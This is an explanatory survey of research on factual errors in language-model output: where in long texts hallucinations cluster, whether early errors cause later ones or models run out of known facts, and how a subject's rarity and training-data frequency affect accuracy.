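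Later bullets were generally less accurate for all five models, whether they summarised two documents or ten, but accuracy rose within the first three bullets. The researchers read examples and found that summaries often opened with broad introductory remarks that matched no specific fact. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to finish with one or two "takeaway" bullets.

The researchers published these accuracies only as curves, but they also tested cutting each summary off after its fifth bullet. For GPT-4o's summaries of two news articles, this lowered the hallucination rate by 6.1 percentage points and recall, the share of the known facts that the summary covers, by 4.7 points. If every summary had eight bullets, for example, a fall of 6.1 points would mean that the last three were wrong about 16 points more often than the first five. For GPT-4o's summaries of conversations, the hallucination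 rate fell by only 2.2 points and recall by 4.6. The cut made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which writes shorter lists.

Many of these errors are unhelpful rather than false. Belém and colleagues read more than 700 bullets and sorted the errors into overlapping categories. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors on news subtopics, 62% were uninformative, such as a paraphrase of the subtopic, and 53% broke the instructions by being off-topic or repetitive. Only 22% misrepresented a detail, and none were fabrications. A closing takeaway, for example, may be true and still count as hallucinated. The content does become less useful, but its accuracy could decline much less.

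### Answers, news summaries and business descriptions

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, had people mark the exact words that the source didn't support. They gave 2,965 inputs to six models, which produced 17,790 responses averaging 131 words. There were three tasks:

- answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages
- summarising news articles
- writing an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business from a structured record and up to three customer reviews.

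Two annotators marked each response independently, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of marked passages, so it is less certain where an error is than whether a response contains one. In total, they marked 14,289 passages.

In the answers and news summaries, errors were significantly more likely towards the end. Niu and colleagues show this with heat maps but give no rates by position, so the size of the increase is unknown. Because the maps use relative position, they approximate an error rate per word, though not per claim.

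The business descriptions, by contrast, had relatively more errors in the first half. Errors about the business's attributes were common there. The records have fields for attributes such as parking, reservations, outdoor seating, Wi-Fi, takeaway, music and ambience. An overview would naturally begin by turning these fields into sentences, with opinions from the reviews presumably coming later. Models often mishandled the structured data, and some treated an empty field as a "no". If the Wi-Fi field was empty, a model might write that the restaurant had no Wi-Fi. The annotators marked such statements as errors because an empty field means only that the information is missing.

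The difficult material in these business descriptions therefore comes early, and someone who checked the end first would start in the wrong half. Position is only a proxy for what the text is about at that point. Pooling the tasks could easily hide this pattern, or the opposite one, because business descriptions make up about a third of the responses but contain 65% of the marked passages.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together produced only 7% of the marked passages. The other 93% came from three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, all from 2023, so the maps mostly show where those four models went wrong.

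### Contradictions in long stories

A story can contradict itself, even though there is no outside source to check it against. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An automatic checker based on OpenAI's o4-mini looked for pairs of conflicting passages, such as a character having blue eyes in one scene and emerald eyes in another. It treats the earlier passage as the fact and the later one as the error.

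This rule alone pushes errors towards the end of a story, because later sentences have more earlier text to contradict. If conflicting pairs were scattered at random, the earlier passage would on average be a third of the way through the story and the later one two thirds. An average error position of 67% would therefore not be evidence that models get worse as they write.

The measured positions are well below that. The last column below is calculated with the formula for the later of two positions $a$ and $b$, $(a + b + |a-b|)/2$, which also holds for averages.

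| Type of contradiction | Fact | Contradiction | Average gap | Later passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and seasons | 23% | 49% | 30% | 51% |
| Geography | 20% | 39% | 31% | 45% |
| Quantities | 23% | 41% | 24% | 44% |
| Rules of the story's world | 24% | 39% | 23% | 43% |
| Characters' memories | 22% | 38% | 25% | 43% |
| Names | 22% | 34% | 23% | 40% |
| Narrative perspective | 14% | 12% | 5% | 15% |

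The last column is needed because the checker didn't always label the later passage as the contradiction, as its rule required. If every contradiction came after its fact, the average gap would equal the difference between the two average positions. For geography that difference is 19 points, but the published gap is 31, so in some pairs the "fact" must come after the "contradiction". After correcting for this, the later passage is still, on average, near or before the middle of the story in all seven types. Slips in perspective, such as a switch from "he" to "I", come very early and close to the passage they conflict with.

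Contradictions therefore come earlier than random pairs would. Li and colleagues also found that the number of errors grows roughly in proportion to a story's length. If each new sentence had the same small chance of conflicting with each earlier one, errors would grow with the square of the length, so doubling a story's length would quadruple them. Models seem to do better than that, or else the checker misses a larger share of errors in long texts.

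The second possibility is serious because the checker found only 55% of 1,000 contradictions planted in 200 stories, though two professional web novelists found only about 14% on average. If the checker is more likely to miss contradictions that come late in a story or involve passages thousands of words apart, the averages in the table are too low.

The positions for individual models are even less reliable. GPT-5's contradictions about dates and seasons come on average 91% of the way through a story, but GPT-5 made only 0.09 errors per story, or about 180 in its 1,990 stories, and these are spread over 19 types of contradiction.

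## Why later claims are less accurate

A model could become less accurate as it writes for at least three reasons. An early error could lead to further errors, because a language model bases each new word on everything it has written so far. A long preceding text could impair the model even if every word of it were true. Or the model could use the facts it knows best first and then fill the remaining space with details it knows less well. Zhao and colleagues call these explanations error propagation, long context and facts exhaustion. They predict different results in three experiments:

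| Explanation | Plant an error early in the text | Lengthen the text before a passage on a new topic | Split the same number of words between two topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | later precision falls | precision of the passage falls, because more text contains more errors | little change |
| Long context | no change | precision of the passage falls | no change |
| Facts exhaustion | no change | no change | precision rises |

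Zhao and colleagues measured how much accuracy GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, loses in longer answers, then ran all three on it.

### Short and long answers

The researchers asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the 2023 dataset and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Their judge BAFE, which agrees with people on about 89% of claims, put the precision of the biographies at 94.5% for 100 words, 92.2% for 200 and 90.5% for 500. For the other subjects, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. In both cases, the error rate rose by roughly two thirds between 100 and 500 words.

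Precision seems to fall mostly right after the opening. If a longer biography is a shorter one with more text added, and claims are equally dense throughout, then the second 100 words have a precision of 2 × 92.2 − 94.5 = 89.9%. The last 300 words average only slightly less, at 89.4%. Precision by sentence follows the same pattern, at 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% across all sentences after the first.

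### Runs of errors

To look for error propagation, Zhao and colleagues turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every unsupported claim, and calculated its autocorrelation. This measures whether claims $k$ places apart tend to be right or wrong together:

$$r_k = \frac{d_1 d_{1+k} + d_2 d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}\, d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

Here $d_t$ is the value for claim $t$ (1 for an error, 0 for a correct claim) minus the text's error rate, which is the mean of the series. $N$ is the number of claims and $k$ is the lag. The invented Lindqvist biography, with errors in claims 4, 8 and 9, becomes the series 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Its mean is 0.3, so each error is 0.7 above the mean and each correct claim is 0.3 below it.

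Lag 1 has nine pairs of neighbouring claims. One pair has two errors and adds 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, four pairs have one error and add −0.21 each, and four have none and add 0.09 each. The total is 0.01. Dividing it by the formula's denominator, 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.1, gives about 0.005, or practically no correlation. If claims 7, 8 and 9 had been wrong instead, the result would have been 0.48.

In GPT-4o's biographies, the correlation between errors in consecutive claims (lag 1) averaged about 0.1, and it was close to zero at longer lags. Because errors are rare in these texts, even this correlation, which Zhao and colleagues call weak, implies that an error roughly doubles the chance that the next claim is wrong. With an error rate of 9.5%, a claim would be wrong about 19% of the time after an error and 9% of the time after a correct claim.

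Still, an effect that lasts for one claim can't produce a decline over hundreds of words. Even if the whole correlation were causal, ten errors would cause only about one more. Some of the correlation probably isn't causal, since neighbouring claims can both be wrong because they concern the same obscure event.

### A false first sentence

Correlation can't establish the cause, so Zhao and colleagues also falsified the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from both the original and the false version. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

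| First sentence | Its own precision | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Falsified | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

After a false opening, the second sentence was half a point worse, but the continuation as a whole was slightly better. Evidently, an early error doesn't have to make the rest of a text worse.

This is a mild test, though. Most claims in the falsified sentences were still true, and hardly anything else in Ford's biography depends on his date of birth. Much more of it would have to change to stay consistent with a false profession. GPT-4o also presumably knows when Ford was born, whereas a model's own errors are more likely where it knows less. The continuations also shrank from 60.4 claims to 58.6, so GPT-4o may have left out a few risky details.

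### More text before the same passage

In the next experiment, GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, then 200 words on their career. Precision, measured only on the career section, was 92.5% after a short section on early life and 92.3% after one of about 400 words. When the first section was about personal life, precision rose slightly with that section's length, from 92.5% to 92.8%.

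This result is evidence against both error propagation and long context as explanations. The longer openings presumably contained several times as many errors as the short ones. GPT-4o made those errors itself, so in that respect this is a better test than the planted dates.

But about 100 words always came before the career section, and length may reduce accuracy earlier than that. In the DNA task of Amit and colleagues, where models replace each letter with its partner, accuracy fell as the answer grew, even when the share of correct earlier letters stayed the same. They estimate that 95% of this drop came within the first 67 letters. If the same is true of prose, most of the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy had already happened before the comparison began. Five hundred words is also short compared with a research report or a long conversation, and HalluHard found that errors become more common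 in later turns.

### One topic or two

In the last experiment, GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two, and the researchers combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Precision was higher with two topics for every pair, at 88.3% against 86.0% for early life and career, and 85.4% against 82.5% for early life and personal life. Facts exhaustion predicts this, because 200 words about someone's childhood require fewer obscure details than 400.

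The overall level of these figures also supports it. An unrestricted 500-word biography had a precision of 90.5%, compared with 82.5% for 400 words confined to early life or personal life. Restricting the subject matter therefore lowered GPT-4o's precision by eight points, twice the drop from a fivefold increase in length.

A change of topic could also interrupt a chain of related errors, so the experiment doesn't exclude propagation within a topic. Exhaustion doesn't explain every mistake either. Zhao and colleagues illustrate exhaustion with two biographies of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru. The 200-word version wrongly states that he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. But the 100-word version had already covered that appointment and dated it to February 2010, so running out of facts doesn't explain GPT-4o's error.

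Tu and colleagues provide some separate evidence that models' knowledge is weaker for their later claims. They turned each claim in biographies written by ChatGPT into a question with a proposed answer, and asked ChatGPT whether the answer was right. When they added the option "None of the above", ChatGPT no longer accepted many true claims it had accepted before, more often those from late in the text. Newer models' self-assessments varied less with position.

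### The case for snowballing errors

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that early errors lead to later ones. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given US state had attended a given university, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. Both models nearly always answered yes or no immediately, then justified the answer. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization, but when asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false justifications as wrong when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

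So models do write claims that they can recognise as false. However, a model that has said a prime number isn't prime can only justify that answer with a false factorisation, and few sentences in a biography depend on each other so closely. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesised that models also make false claims to support earlier errors in open-ended text.

Like Min and colleagues in 2023, other researchers have attributed later errors to propagation without isolating its effect. Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro Wikipedia passages and found fewer unsupported claims, but the number still rose towards the end. They said propagation was probably the reason, although a model that had used up the helpful passages would produce the same pattern. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents as a general rule that one small factual error makes later ones more likely.

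A run of errors can look like propagation even when the earlier errors didn't cause the later ones. When Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked models five questions about a topic in one prompt, accuracy fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and rose from 30% to 57% after four right ones. But half of the topics came from rarely viewed Wikipedia articles. Three wrong answers suggest that the model has little information about the topic, in which case the next answer would probably be wrong anyway.

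*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links later errors by AI research agents into chains with the earlier errors that imply them. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started such a chain came in the first third of the process. That is close to chance, since the earlier of two randomly placed errors would fall in the first third about 56% of the time.

#### Experiments that change the earlier text

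Clear evidence that earlier errors lead to later ones comes from repetitive tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum of numbers from a list, and rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Models were less accurate at the hundredth turn when this share was higher. Larger models were affected too, but models that reason before they answer were not.

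Amit and colleagues likewise corrupted or corrected earlier letters in the DNA task. Corrupting letters reduced later accuracy more than correcting them improved it, and the accuracy of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten letters.

In both tasks the earlier answers serve as examples for the next one, so a model that sees many wrong answers may continue the pattern. A single false date in a biography doesn't set such a pattern, but false statements in half the sentences might. Zhao and colleagues didn't test that case.

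Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, ran a similar experiment with facts. They collected 111 answers to obscure questions in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

The control weakens this evidence for propagation. After a different wrong fact, 60.8% of the continuations were free of errors, compared with 54.6% after the correct fact, and the difference wasn't significant. The models also gave the right answer to only 2 of the 111 questions when asked directly. Whether the first fact was true made no detectable difference, so missing knowledge is the more plausible cause of the later errors. The large initial drop is partly a result of selection, since the researchers had chosen answers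 that already contained a chain of errors, and a fresh continuation would often have fewer.

#### Larger models and longer texts

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) makes the strongest case that errors propagate in long factual texts. He tested 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, using Claude with web search to judge the claims. His estimates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct imply that errors rise from about 10% of claims at the start of a biography to 29% at the end, and from 45% to 87% on WildHallucinations. Vazhentsev and colleagues had found no rise for the same model on WildHallucinations in answers of up to 12 claims, so their result probably doesn't hold for longer answers.

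In the Qwen3 models, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio grew with model size. Chakrabarti tried to control for difficult subjects by using only texts with both right and wrong claims, but those texts can still have different error rates. Suppose one biography has 20% errors and another of the same length has 80%, both in random order. Together, they have an error rate of 68% after a wrong claim and 32% after a right one, a ratio of 2.1, even though no error led to another. The autocorrelation formula avoids this problem by subtracting each text's own error rate.

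The ratio's growth with model size is also partly arithmetic. The smallest model was wrong 74% of the time even after a correct claim, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35.

Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing, by running a stronger model alongside each one. After the first unsupported claim, the method made the writing model less likely to choose words on which the two models showed unusual disagreement. With the best setting for each model, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the text.

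The method keeps the average disagreement constant, so it doesn't simply replace the weaker model with the stronger one. But the stronger model still influences which words become less likely, and its knowledge could prevent errors whatever their cause. The first false claim also stays in the text. The experiment therefore shows that later errors can be avoided even after an early one, but not that the early one caused them.

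### Clumps within a phrase

Errors cluster strongly over a few words. Two analyses use RAGTruth, the dataset in which people marked the exact words that a source didn't support. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) found that the marked passages had a median length of six to eight tokens, depending on the model. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) labelled whole words and found a median of five. A word was wrong 90.2% of the time if the previous word was wrong, but only 0.6% of the time if the previous word was right.

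We can infer little from this 150-fold difference about how one claim affects another. If a restaurant overview includes the invented detail "free parking behind the building", all five words count as wrong, but there is only one mistake. The two probabilities correspond to a correlation of about 0.9 between neighbouring words, compared with 0.1 between neighbouring claims in GPT-4o's biographies. The texts differ, but a gap this large suggests that most clumps of wrong words are single phrases.

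Within a phrase, earlier words seem to commit the model to what follows. Snel and Oh tested whether a model's uncertainty about its next word reveals errors, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Uncertainty scored close to 0.8 on the first wrong token and barely more than 0.5 on later ones. Once a model has picked the wrong month, it can complete the date as confidently as it would a true one. Chakrabarti found that this uncertainty halves within one token of the start of a false claim, while the model's disagreement with a stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve.

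A checker who finds an error should therefore verify the rest of the sentence. They have much less reason to suspect the next paragraph, unless the error suggests that the model has little information about the whole subject.

### New topics and search

If exhausted knowledge is the main cause, position is a stand-in for how obscure a detail is. A model may be more accurate on the twentieth claim about Harrison Ford than on the second claim about a provincial judge. In a report on several topics, accuracy should recover whenever the topic changes. Position within each section would then be a better guide than a single boundary between "early" and "late" claims, which would group the best-known facts about the last topic with the obscure details of earlier ones. The experiment with two topics fits this prediction, but its published figures are averages over whole answers, so they don't show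 whether precision recovers when the topic changes.

Search has so far reduced the number of errors without removing the decline in accuracy, though it should weaken that decline because the model no longer has to rely on memory. Biographies still became less accurate towards the end when PerplexityAI wrote them using web search and when Tu and colleagues generated them from Wikipedia passages. A model can also run out of retrieved information, which may cover a person's career well but not their childhood. Reliance on memory also doesn't explain why summaries get worse near the end, which Yang and colleagues linked to the model paying less attention to its source.

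More searching can make research agents less accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that as agents went from 2 to 150 tool calls, such as web searches, the accuracy of their cited claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. Over 92% of the links still worked and over 92% led to relevant content, so the agents were finding suitable pages but misreporting them. These figures are averages for whole reports, so it's unclear whether the errors were concentrated near the end. But for agents like these, the amount of material behind a claim may affect its accuracy more than its position in the text does.

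## Rare people, places and things

Language models make more mistakes about obscure subjects than about famous ones. In 2023, Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's biographies had a factual precision of 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the least known, which means the error rate was about four times as high for the least known.

OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so Min and colleagues estimated rarity from Wikipedia. They looked up each person's Wikipedia mentions and page views, then used the higher number, because either can be too low when software fails to match a name to a page. They sorted people into five bands, from "very rare" (below 100) to "very frequent" (100,000 or more), and sampled evenly across the bands and four world regions.

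The 183 people are split into bands of only about 37 each. ChatGPT also declined to write 26 of the biographies, and if most of those were of obscure people, the 16% comes from even fewer texts. That figure is also somewhat too low, because Wikipedia leaves out some true facts. If 10% of the unsupported claims were true, as Min and colleagues found when they searched the web for 30 of them, the real precision for the least-known people would be about 24%. Even if 27% were true, about the highest rate consistent with so small a sample, precision would be 39%, half the figure for famous people.

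### Short questions and web search

Researchers had already seen the effect in trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, an open model with public training data, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

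People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents the first time, so accuracy depends on the documents themselves.

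Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) likewise found in *When Not to Trust Language Models* that models answer questions more accurately when the subject is popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

Search removes most of this disadvantage in short questions, but it helped much less with biographies. PerplexityAI searched the web before writing, yet its precision was half as high for the rarest people as for the best known. One good document can answer a trivia question, but a biography needs enough material for dozens of claims. Searching for an obscure person can also return pages about someone else. In the 2023 data, one biography of a John Estes described the actor William Estes instead. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained at least one sentence unrelated to the person, compared with about 1% of ChatGPT's.

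### Subjects without a Wikipedia page

Everyone in the 2023 data has a Wikipedia page, but many of the things that people ask chatbots about do not. In *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), 52% of the subjects, which include companies, software, podcasts and people, had no page. The 15 models tested consistently made more errors about subjects without a page than about the rest.

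The judge compared claims with web pages from a Google search, about six per subject, so the lack of a Wikipedia page doesn't by itself cause those errors. However, subjects without a Wikipedia page may have less coverage on the web, which would make more true claims look unsupported. The researchers also dropped subjects for which they found no usable web page, so the most obscure ones are missing.

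Four of the 15 models could search the web. Three of them wrote more error-free answers with search than without it, but the fourth, Perplexity's Sonar-Large, wrote fewer.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is still less accurate about obscure subjects when it writes from memory. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5 and two small open models to write about rivers, natural disasters and car models, with 1,000 of each. They ranked the subjects within each category by Wikipedia page views in 2024 and split each ranking into three tiers with equal total views. The top tier is very small, since 81 rivers attract a third of all views of river pages.

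The table gives factual precision in English. In the first three columns of figures, the judge used only the subject's own Wikipedia page. In the last two, it could also use ten pages from a Wikipedia search.

| Model and subject | Most viewed | Middle | Least viewed | Most viewed, more evidence | Least viewed, more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% | 66% | 53% |
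| GPT-5, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5, cars | 77% | 72% | 63% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B, rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% | 55% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B, disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% | 70% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B, cars | 53% | 48% | 32% | 52% | 35% |

In every row, precision falls as page views fall, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the number of pages used as evidence. For GPT-5, the gap between the most and least viewed rivers is 24 points with one page and 13 points with more than one.

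This is partly because thin pages leave out true facts. The extra pages raised Llama's precision on the least viewed subjects by 3 to 5 points.

The gap narrowed for GPT-5 mostly because extra evidence lowered its measured precision on the most viewed subjects by 8 to 12 points. More evidence can't make a true claim false, so the drop comes from a change in how the judge rated claims. The judge reads only five passages per claim, and passages from other pages may have displaced the useful ones.

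Short pages could matter more outside this dataset, because Braslavski and colleagues left out stubs, the pages that Wikipedia's editors mark as too short. More than half of the English pages about rivers are stubs. Because stubs are excluded, the "least viewed" tier includes fairly well-known things, such as the River Yare and the Renault Avantime.

The researchers could check river lengths without a language model's verdict by comparing them with Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database. Llama's average error was 7% of the true length for the most viewed rivers and 63% for the least viewed. The pattern was much weaker for GPT-5, whose average error was 10% for the most viewed, 4% for the middle tier and 17% for the least viewed. Errors in Wikidata can distort these averages. In 2025, for example, it listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156 miles.

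#### A newer model with no drop for rare subjects

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, found no such decline for GPT-5.4. They prompted models to list what they knew about a subject as short three-part statements, such as "Lindqvist, born in, Uppsala". They then sorted subjects by how many statements Wikidata holds about them and tested 200 subjects and 500 claims per group:

| Model | Fewer than 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
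|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46% | 43% | 43% |

With 500 claims per group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 5 or 6 points. DeepSeek's 11-point rise is probably real, Llama's result is flat, and GPT-5.4's 7-point fall is borderline.

Rarity may still matter for strong models. Giordano and Razniewski excluded articles under 2,000 characters and subjects with fewer than 10 Wikidata statements, so the rarest subjects in their study weren't very rare. GPT-5.4 also covered more of the reference material for the best-documented subjects (47% against 34%), and those extra claims may be about more obscure details.

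The reference material could also bias the comparison against famous subjects, the opposite of the bias from a thin Wikipedia page. For each subject, it consisted of the Wikipedia article and at most 20 web documents. In a test on 100 subjects, 20 documents contained only 41% of the information in 200. Famous subjects have far more than 20 documents on the web, so the cap probably leaves out more true facts about them than about obscure subjects.

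*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests why the effect could shrink as models improve. It compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages, and tested separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall it. Small models such as Gemma3-4B hadn't stored many of the rare facts. Frontier models had stored far more of them, but often couldn't recall them when asked directly.

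*Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model, was still substantially less precise about people in the two rarest bands of the 2023 biographies. None of these tests let the model search the web, so they don't show how well search now compensates for rarity.

### Facts that appear once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala first gave a mathematical argument for why models should make errors about rare facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

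Birthdays are the standard example because no rule predicts them. Suppose the training data contain ten statements of someone's birthday. Five are about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and two about people who each appear once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen once, here 2 in 10, to predict how often the next item will be new. About 20% of further birthday statements should therefore be about people who aren't in the data. A model can only guess those people's birthdays, and it will be right about once in 365 times.

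The number of people who appear only once in the data can be used to estimate how many don't appear at all. A model could memorise every birthday it had read, including those it had read only once, and still get the birthdays of the missing people wrong.

In the formal version, let $N$ be the number of training examples and $sr$ the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Let $E$ be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

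$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them about people who appear once, $sr$ is 0.2. The second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model ($\delta = 0$) must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements and the same share, the third term grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed floor drops to about 8%.

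The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The training data contain no false statements.
- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The model later receives the same mix of questions as in training.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contain mistakes or state facts in several ways. The second assumption matters most for comparing types of claim. It holds well for birthdays, but a surname often suggests a person's nationality, so a model can be right about the nationality of someone who isn't in its training data.

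#### Why the floor doesn't apply to every chatbot

Calibration means that a model's probabilities match how often things are true. The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration, which concerns the answers to which the model assigns a higher probability than a random guess would, here 1 in 364. The quantity $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to these answers and how often they occur in real text.

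A model that put all its probability on "I don't know" when asked about unfamiliar people would differ from real text, which would state their birthdays. In the example, $\delta$ would be about 0.2 and there would be no floor. The model would make no errors about birthdays, but it would imitate its training text poorly.

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, tend to be well calibrated, but further training to make them helpful can change this. GPT-4 was well calibrated at first and became less so after this training. A finished chatbot could therefore fall below the floor by declining to answer, although Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of AI models reward guessing.

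Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the argument by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained very simple models, which generate each item from the previous one alone, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The share of false statements stayed lower because miscalibration also rose, which reduces the minimum error rate the argument predicts.

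They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and found the same relationship. When they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training, T5-Small made about 40% fewer false statements, although the share of facts seen only once stayed the same. The models were far smaller than a chatbot, so the experiments support the mechanism but don't show how many errors it causes in GPT-5.

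### Rarity and position

If models run out of facts as they write, they should run out sooner when they know little about the subject. Spataru and colleagues compared drift scores across the rarity bands of the 2023 study. Their drift score measures how cleanly a text divides into a correct beginning and an incorrect remainder. The scores of LLaMA-2-70B's biographies formed a single cluster for the best-known people, but increasingly split into a high cluster and a low one for rarer people.

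Spataru and colleagues suggested that when the model writes about an obscure person, it either gets a few facts right and then starts making errors, or has only vague information and mixes right and wrong claims throughout. A checker could use position to find errors only in the first case.

The score itself could produce much of this split. If only one of a biography's 44 claims is right and it comes first, the text scores a perfect 1, because everything before the best cut is right and everything after it is wrong. The score falls to 0.75 if the correct claim comes second and to 0.55 if it comes tenth. For people about whom the model gets almost everything wrong, the two clusters may therefore show little more than whether the opening claim was correct.

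ChatGPT's precision is 16% for the least-known people, so it hardly matters where a checker looks in a text about them. Even if the error rate were 70% in the first half and 98% in the second, a claim in either half would still be more likely wrong than right. Position can help more when errors are less common, provided that they do come late in the text.

### Rating the subject or the claim

The long-form studies above each rate how well known the subject of the whole text is. This helps someone choose which of many biographies to check, but not which claims to check within one, because every claim in a biography has the same rating. The same problem arises in a long research report with one main subject, even though the report may mention hundreds of other people, places and organisations, some much better known than others.

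The theory is about the rarity of facts, not of subjects. A famous actor's date of birth appears on thousands of pages, but the name of their first drama teacher may appear on one. Conversely, the few facts online about an obscure botanist might be in every article about her.

Kandpal and colleagues provide the best evidence that this difference matters. They also counted the documents that mention a question's subject, whether or not they mention the answer. This simpler count also predicted accuracy over all questions, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. The amount a model has read about Dante is therefore a poor predictor of whether it knows a fact about him that almost nobody has written down.

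Some errors become more common as subjects become better known. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted factual answers by Llama-3-8B into correct answers, errors that draw on the model's associations with the subject, and errors unrelated to those associations. Association errors rose from 1% of answers about the least viewed subjects to 14% of answers about the most viewed, while correct answers rose from 5% to 52%. Association errors made up almost a third of all errors about the most viewed subjects, but a checker who looked only at obscure subjects would rarely see one.

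No study has rated the rarity of each name in each claim of a long text and compared error rates within the same text. Kandpal and colleagues' result makes it likely that such ratings would help, but that result comes from one-line answers by models from 2022 and earlier.

### Measures that a checker can look up

Page views are free and easy to find, but only for subjects with a Wikipedia page. They also measure current interest, not the amount of text about a subject in a model's training data. For example, Braslavski and colleagues' middle tier includes the 2024 floods in Spain, but Llama-3-8B's training data end in March 2023. For recent events, a checker should compare the date with the model's cutoff before looking at popularity.

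The available measures of rarity don't agree closely enough to be interchangeable. For pages about cars, views correlated most strongly with the number of edits (0.73), while for pages about disasters they correlated most strongly with the number of links from other pages (0.68). Views of the English and Chinese pages about the same disaster had a correlation of only 0.16, so a disaster that is obscure to English readers may be well known to Chinese ones.

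For subjects without a page, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues used the perplexity of the name, a measure of how improbable the name is according to a language model. Perplexity is quick to calculate with an open model, but it rates the words rather than the thing they refer to. An obscure organisation can have a name made of very ordinary words, as with the Digital Markets Unit, one of their subjects.

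Search hits have a similar weakness because different things can share a name. English Wikipedia has pages on eight Colorado Rivers, and without the explanations in brackets, 3,293 of its river names would refer to more than one river. Citation counts avoid most of this confusion for cited papers.

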